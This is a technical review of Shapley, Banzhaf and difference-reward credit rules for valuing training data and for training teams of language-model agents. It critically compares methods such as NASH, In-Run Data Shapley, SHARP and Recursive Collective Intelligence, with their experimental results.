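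The paper's example has three data sources and a test set in three equal parts, X, Y and Z. In the first case, each source covers a different part. In the second, sources 1 and 2 both cover X and Y, and source 3 covers Z. Every source has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But any pair of sources scores 2/3 in the first case, while in the second, the pair 1 and 2 scores 2/3 and the pair 1 and 3 scores 1. The Banzhaf values are also all 1/3 in both cases, and the theorem extends to Banzhaf and leave-one-out credit.

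Selection does work for some value functions. One case is a mixture of good and bad data in which swapping a bad example for a good one never lowers the score. Choosing as many examples as there are good ones then gives the best set. A more general case is

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), summed over the examples i in S,

where f is any increasing function. Each example has a fixed strength wᵢ, so the order of merit is the same whatever else is in the training set. But if one example is at least as good as another in every coalition, every semivalue ranks it at least as high. Banzhaf selection therefore works in both cases too, and neither is a reason to want efficiency.

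Wang, Yang and colleagues tested Data Shapley with logistic regression. On clean data, it did slightly better or worse than random selection, and far worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When they flipped many of the labels, it matched or beat the best random subset. Shapley credit is good for finding harmful examples, but a single number for each example can't show which good examples duplicate each other.

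Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep more of that information. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each test question. For the second world above, with the three parts as questions, the credits are:

| Source | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

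Averaging over the questions gives back the ordinary values, by additivity, and loses the distinction. NASH instead adds up the selected examples' credits for each question and applies diminishing returns before combining the questions. It picks examples one at a time to maximise

Σ −exp(−λ × total credit for the question), summed over questions,

where λ is a positive constant. Sources 1 and 2 have totals of 1, 1 and 0, while sources 1 and 3 have ½, ½ and 1. Both add up to 2, but the second pair scores higher for every λ because it leaves no question without credit.

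Tian and colleagues tested NASH on small classifiers and on fine-tuning two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, to judge film reviews, paraphrases and logical entailment. NASH beat Data Shapley and the other methods at every selection size in the main comparison. Data Shapley did fairly well on some of the language tasks, where data quality varied more. Banzhaf selection could also be no better than random, and NASH improved it too. The problem therefore comes from adding up one score per example as if examples didn't interact, and changing the semivalue doesn't fix it.

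### Data Shapley in one training run

Retraining a large language model on thousands of subsets takes too much compute to be feasible. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) instead defines a separate game for each training step. The players are the examples in that step's batch, and v(S) is how much the step would have lowered the loss (the model's error) on validation data if it had used only the examples in S. An example's credit for the run is the sum of its credits over all steps.

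Because each step is small, they approximate v with a straight line. An example z then gets

η × ∇ℓ(validation) · ∇ℓ(z),

where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The credit is positive if learning from z also helps on the validation data. In this approximation, z adds the same amount to every coalition, so the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out credit are all equal. A more accurate version adds interactions between pairs of examples. Shapley and Banzhaf still agree there, because both give each example half of an interaction. Efficiency holds in both versions, but Banzhaf weights would have produced the same numbers.

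Researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. About 16 per cent of the texts had negative credit under the more accurate version of the credit calculation. When the researchers removed these texts and retrained the model, it needed about 25 per cent fewer steps to reach the same test loss, though computing the credits had taken a full training run. Removing texts based on estimated leave-one-out credit worked slightly less well.

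Credit also changed during training. For a validation text about mathematics, general web pages helped at first, then briefly did harm, and ended up with almost no effect. Values computed from a finished model would not show these changes, which matter to a trainer choosing which data to use next.

The original method computes credits for plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with an optimiser called Adam. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends the method to Adam. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) applies Shapley values to a later stage of training, in which models learn from people's preferences between answers. Its players are whole preference data sets, so there are far fewer coalitions to consider.

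### Paying the owners of data

Defenders of efficiency reply that data has owners. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) want to divide profits among data contributors in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, and Ghorbani and Zou ask how to compensate patients for their records. These payments must add up to the amount available, so a ranking isn't enough. In the four-example case, Banzhaf credits add up to 46, but there are only 40 points to share.

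Scaling the Banzhaf credits down so that they sum to 40 breaks additivity. An owner whose data went into two products could then be paid a different amount depending on whether the accountant treated the products together or separately. The Shapley value is the only semivalue that avoids this problem, which is a good argument for it when credits are used for payment.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues want owners to receive royalties even when a model's output copies none of their wording. In their test, a Wikipedia text about a musician ranked around 140th out of about 320,000 for its contribution to a new story on a similar topic. But this ranking is little help in deciding how large the royalty should be.

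Efficiency fixes the total credit but not the shares, which still depend on v. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that a linear regression with 100 inputs has no unique solution for fewer than 100 records, so someone has to choose a value for such small sets. One widely used software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default. If a valuer gave single examples a score of zero in the four-example case, A's Shapley value would fall from 12.5 to 9.5 and B's would rise from 10.5 to 12.8. The total would still be 40, and the model trained on all four would be the same. Diehl and Wilson show that a dishonest valuer can search through such choices with little computation to favour particular owners. Tamine, Vono and Heymann (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, propose a measure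 of how far the results shift when v changes, and find that the choice of semivalue can make the shift larger or smaller.

Payment also gives owners a reason to manipulate what they submit, for example by copying or altering data. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) studies semivalues that reward honest submissions. A semivalue that rewards honesty regardless of what the other owners submit puts all its weight on the empty coalition, so it pays each owner what their data would be worth alone. In the four-example case, that rule would pay out 44 in total for a model worth 40.

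## Experiments that compare credit rules

Most experiments on credit compare whole training methods, which differ in their networks, baselines and how they estimate coalition values. A better test of the axioms would change only the credit rule. A few studies come close, either by calculating credit for the same team under two rules or by training the same team under different rules.

### Two measures of the same team

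Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, compared Shapley values with a difference reward called Agent Importance. At every step, they copied the simulation once for each agent, made that agent do nothing in its copy, and recorded how far the team's immediate reward fell. An agent's importance is the average drop in reward across its copies over all the steps of an evaluation.

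The main comparison used two simulations with four agents each. In one, agents gather food, and some items need several agents at once. In the other, robots carry shelves around a warehouse. Both simulations also record each agent's individual reward, which the agents never see. For each agent, Agent Importance, the Shapley value and the individual reward were all correlated with one another at 0.98 or higher. The Shapley value matched the ranking by individual reward somewhat more often than Agent Importance did.

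This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a robot delivers a shelf by itself and the two rules therefore give it nearly the same credit at any given step. Correlations also ignore scale. If every item of food needed two agents, each agent's importance would be twice its Shapley value, but the two would still correlate perfectly. The two rules agreed less closely in Lu and colleagues' teams of language models, where agents depend on one another more.

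Shapley values take far more computation than Agent Importance. With 20 agents there are about a million coalitions, and Mahjoub and colleagues needed about two hours to calculate the Shapley values for a single step. Agent Importance needs only 21 rewards. But it uses a lot of memory because it copies the simulation for every agent. The timing runs, which went up to 50 agents, needed as much as 200 GB.

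The study didn't train any agents with either measure. It used Agent Importance to explain why some algorithms outperform others, and on the food task it treated evenly spread importance as a sign of good cooperation. But in a simulated battle, the best strategy sacrifices some marines early, so good play makes importance uneven. Evenly spread importance may therefore help explain one result but would be a poor target for training.

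### SHARP uses a single removal

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, uses its credits for training. One language model acts as both a planner, which divides a question into subtasks, and several workers, which search the web or run code. A worker's credit is the reward for the full run minus the reward when that worker's part is removed. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the credit is 1, 0 or −1.

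SHARP uses a difference reward, despite the "Shapley" in its full name. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes SHARP as sampling coalitions, but SHARP's formula contains no sampling.

Each agent's training reward is 0.9 times the team's reward, plus 0.9 times its own credit, plus 0.1 times a score for using its tools correctly. The scores below are for Qwen3-8B. MATPO trains a planner and workers on a shared reward.

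| Method | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

The paper's headline figure is a 14.05 per cent gain for SHARP over the average of four multi-agent methods, one of which had no training. The gain over MATPO, the strongest of the four, is 5.7 per cent, or 1.75 points.

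An ablation on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, varied which agents received individual credit. Accuracy was 47.00 per cent with no individual credit, 47.60 with credit for the planner only, 48.00 with credit for the workers only, and 50.76 with both. The paper concludes that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other. But the test set has only 200 questions, so the two smaller gains amount to one or two questions each. At this accuracy, the standard error of a score is about 3.5 points, although comparing methods on the same questions removes some of that error.

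Calculating credit for every worker also nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. A fairer comparison would have given the shared-reward method the same extra time to do more runs. SHARP's advocates can reply that the extra time is needed only during training, and that the trained team then uses fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

After training, about 13 per cent of worker calls had positive credit, 4 per cent had negative credit and the other 83 per cent had zero. The paper suggests that many of the zero-credit calls are redundant or neutral. Some may instead have found a crucial fact that another worker also found, since single removal gives no credit for duplicates. SHARP still improved on the shared reward.

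One of the paper's examples of a harmful worker shows a different problem, an error in the reward, which changing the credit rule can't fix. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the team's answer was marked wrong. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which was marked right, so the worker got negative credit for being accurate.

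### Own success, team reward and Shapley credit

He, Cai and colleagues made the most direct comparison between Shapley credit and simpler rewards in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026). They trained teams of four copies of a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, to find contradictions planted in software documentation. A team's answer combines all its members' claims, counting duplicates once.

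They illustrate three credit rules with one run. There are four contradictions to find. Each one found adds 0.25 to the score, and each false claim subtracts 0.0625. The last column adds the difference reward, which they didn't include:

| Member | Claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True findings A and B | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
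| 2 | True finding A, one false claim | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 | −0.063 |
| 3 | Three false claims | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Sum | | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 |

Shapley credit and the difference reward both assign the penalty for every false claim to the member who made it. They differ only on finding A, which two members reported. Shapley credit splits the credit for a duplicated finding between its reporters. He and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to copy, but half the credit is still an incentive. Under the difference reward, the second report of A would get no credit.

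The main experiment scores teams by F1 instead, which is 2h/(r + t) for a team that makes r claims, of which h are true, when there are t contradictions to find. On the same run, F1 gives these credits:

| Member | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

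Under the own-success rule, member 3 loses nothing by making false claims, because its own F1 would be zero without them. Shapley credit penalizes false claims, but less than the difference reward does, because it averages over smaller coalitions, including the empty one, where there is no good score to lower.

After 40 training steps, the teams had these results, in per cent, on 16 new sets of documents. Precision is the share of a team's claims that are true, and recall is the share of contradictions that the team finds.

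| Training | Recall, 4 members | Precision, 4 members | F1, 4 members | Precision, 8 members | F1, 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Own success | 5.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 10.2 |
| Team reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

Training with the own-success rule, an example of misaligned credit, more than doubled the model's F1 when it worked alone, but teams of the trained model did worse than untrained teams.

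The team reward is harder to judge, because low precision alone doesn't mean that the credit is bad. An extra claim raises expected F1 whenever its chance of being true is above F1/2, so when F1 is about 10 per cent, even a claim with a 6 per cent chance helps. For teams of four, the team reward raised F1 slightly. Shapley credit raised it much more, but mainly through precision, and its higher recall amounted to about six more findings than the team reward out of a possible 640. For teams of eight, Shapley credit beat no training by only 0.6 points of F1.

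### What the confidence intervals cover

He and colleagues report confidence intervals for a separate version of the task, in which each member can open only part of the documentation. The intervals compare trained teams of four with untrained ones:

| Credit | Training steps | Gain in recall (95% interval) | Gain in F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, with citations | 20 | 1.9 (0.8 to 3.1) | 3.0 (1.2 to 5.2) |
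| Shapley, without citations | 20 | 2.2 (0.5 to 4.1) | 2.5 (0.2 to 5.0) |
| Shapley, with citations | 40 | 3.8 (1.2 to 6.4) | 4.6 (1.1 to 8.4) |

These intervals are good evidence that training with this credit helps. The comparison didn't include a team reward or any other individual credit, so it doesn't show whether this credit is better than those.

The rows with citations also use more than the Shapley value. Half of each member's positive share goes to the teammates whose messages it cites. If fᵢ is what member i then has, its training credit is

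rᵢ = 0.25R + 0.75 × N × fᵢ,

where R is the team's reward and N is the number of members. The credits add up to N times the reward, so efficiency survives apart from a constant factor. The other three axioms don't. A member who claims nothing still gets 0.25R, which violates the null player axiom. Two members with identical claims can get different credit if teammates cite only one of them, which violates symmetry. And because only positive shares move, the credit isn't additive. This is the credit behind the paper's main Shapley results.

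The score mattered as much as the credit rule. He and colleagues tracked how many claims each team made during training and how many of them were true:

| Score | Credit | Training steps | Claims per run | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the altered passage | Shapley, with citations | 41 | 2.1 to 17.7 | 0.33 to 0.12 |
| Recall | Own success | 27–31 | 0.8 to 36.0 | 0.34 to 0.05 |
| Recall | Shapley, without citations | 8–10 | 3.0 to 4.1 | 0.30 to 0.24 |
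| F1 | Shapley, with citations | 6–10 | 3.6 to 4.8 | 0.25 to 0.20 |
| Penalty for false claims | Shapley, with citations | 10–12 | 3.1 to between 0.8 and 1.8 | 0.28 to between 0.42 and 0.54 |

In the first row, Shapley credit led to a great many false claims because the score didn't penalise them. In the last row, the score deducted half as much for a false claim as it added for a true one, and the teams became more careful but also reported fewer true findings. The 36.0 claims under own success and the 4.1 under Shapley credit can't be compared fairly, because the own-success run had about three times as much training.

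The F1 row is puzzling because precision fell during the first ten steps, yet it was 58.4 per cent on new documents after 40 steps. The two results come from different documents and stages of training, so they don't contradict each other, but the improvement must have come late or depended on the documents.

### How much the Shapley average adds

None of these experiments trains the same team with Shapley credit and with single removals. Chen and colleagues, who reward sets of mathematics answers for covering different lines of reasoning, come closest with the ablation in which they replaced the Shapley value with removal. Lu and colleagues compared the two rules for choosing which agent's prompt to improve, which involves no training of the model. The gains can be set side by side, in percentage points:

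| Study | Gain over a rule that ignores marginal contributions | Gain of the Shapley value over single removal |
|---|---|---|
| *Who Deserves the Reward?* | 3.8 on MuSiQue, using single removal | Not tested |
| He and colleagues | 5.0 in F1, using modified Shapley credit | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | 8.0 on average across five mathematics benchmarks | 0.8 |
| Lu and colleagues | Not tested | 1.1 |

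The comparisons in the middle column don't isolate the effect of the credit rule. The 8.0-point gain is for Qwen3-4B, measured against training with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that scores each answer by its own correctness, so the two methods reward different things. With a smaller model, Chen and colleagues' method beat DQO, which also encourages diverse answers, by only 2.4 points. SHARP took nearly twice as long to train as its version without individual credit.

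Most of the gain seems to come from measuring what each player adds, and removing each player once is enough to get much of it. Averaging over coalitions adds about one point in the two studies that tested it. Chen and colleagues' 0.8-point gain is evidence for this averaging, not for the efficiency axiom, because they rescale both sets of credits to the same total. SQDDPG's poor record on StarCraft is also evidence against the axioms being the main cause of success.

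Most papers couldn't reliably detect an effect of one point. Zhang found 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026 and audited 42 of them in detail. Of those 42, 39 tested what happens without their credit method, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget of the methods they compared. Ten repeated the training, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. About half quantified the overhead of their credit method.

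### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare Shapley credit with leave-one-out credit for training interacting agents at equal compute. There also seem to be few methods to compare at the finest level, where credit goes to individual messages. Among the 84 entries in an earlier survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, only C3 explicitly estimates counterfactual credit at that level.

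The contradiction task would be an easy place to start. A team of four has 15 non-empty coalitions, and scoring one only requires merging its members' lists of claims. Shapley credit and difference rewards could therefore use the same model outputs and almost the same amount of compute. Adding the Banzhaf value would help separate the effect of averaging over coalitions from the effect of efficiency. The experiment would need several training runs per rule, and it should leave out the citation bonus and the share of the team reward.

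The comparison is harder when every coalition needs a new run. These are the runs needed for one episode, including the original:

| Credit | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 1 | 1 |
| Difference rewards | 5 | 11 |
| Exact Shapley values | 15 | 1,023 |

With the same compute, a team of ten can learn from 93 episodes using difference rewards for each episode it could use with exact Shapley values. Estimating Shapley credit from a sample of coalitions takes less compute but adds noise, so a fair test should also include sampled Shapley credit.

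The extra runs needed for difference rewards can be worthwhile. In the team that earns 1 per worker, 11 runs give each of ten agents a difference reward that, with a suitable baseline, contains no noise. Using the same 11 runs as separate episodes with the team reward leaves the noise at about 90 per cent of the signal. Computing exact Shapley values would take 1,023 runs and give the same credits as the difference rewards.

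That example favours difference rewards because the agents' contributions don't interact. Zhang says that no paper has systematically tested whether a fixed budget is better used for more episodes or for finer credit, and conjectures that finer credit is worthwhile in longer tasks. The most informative test would use tasks where agents duplicate or depend on one another's work.
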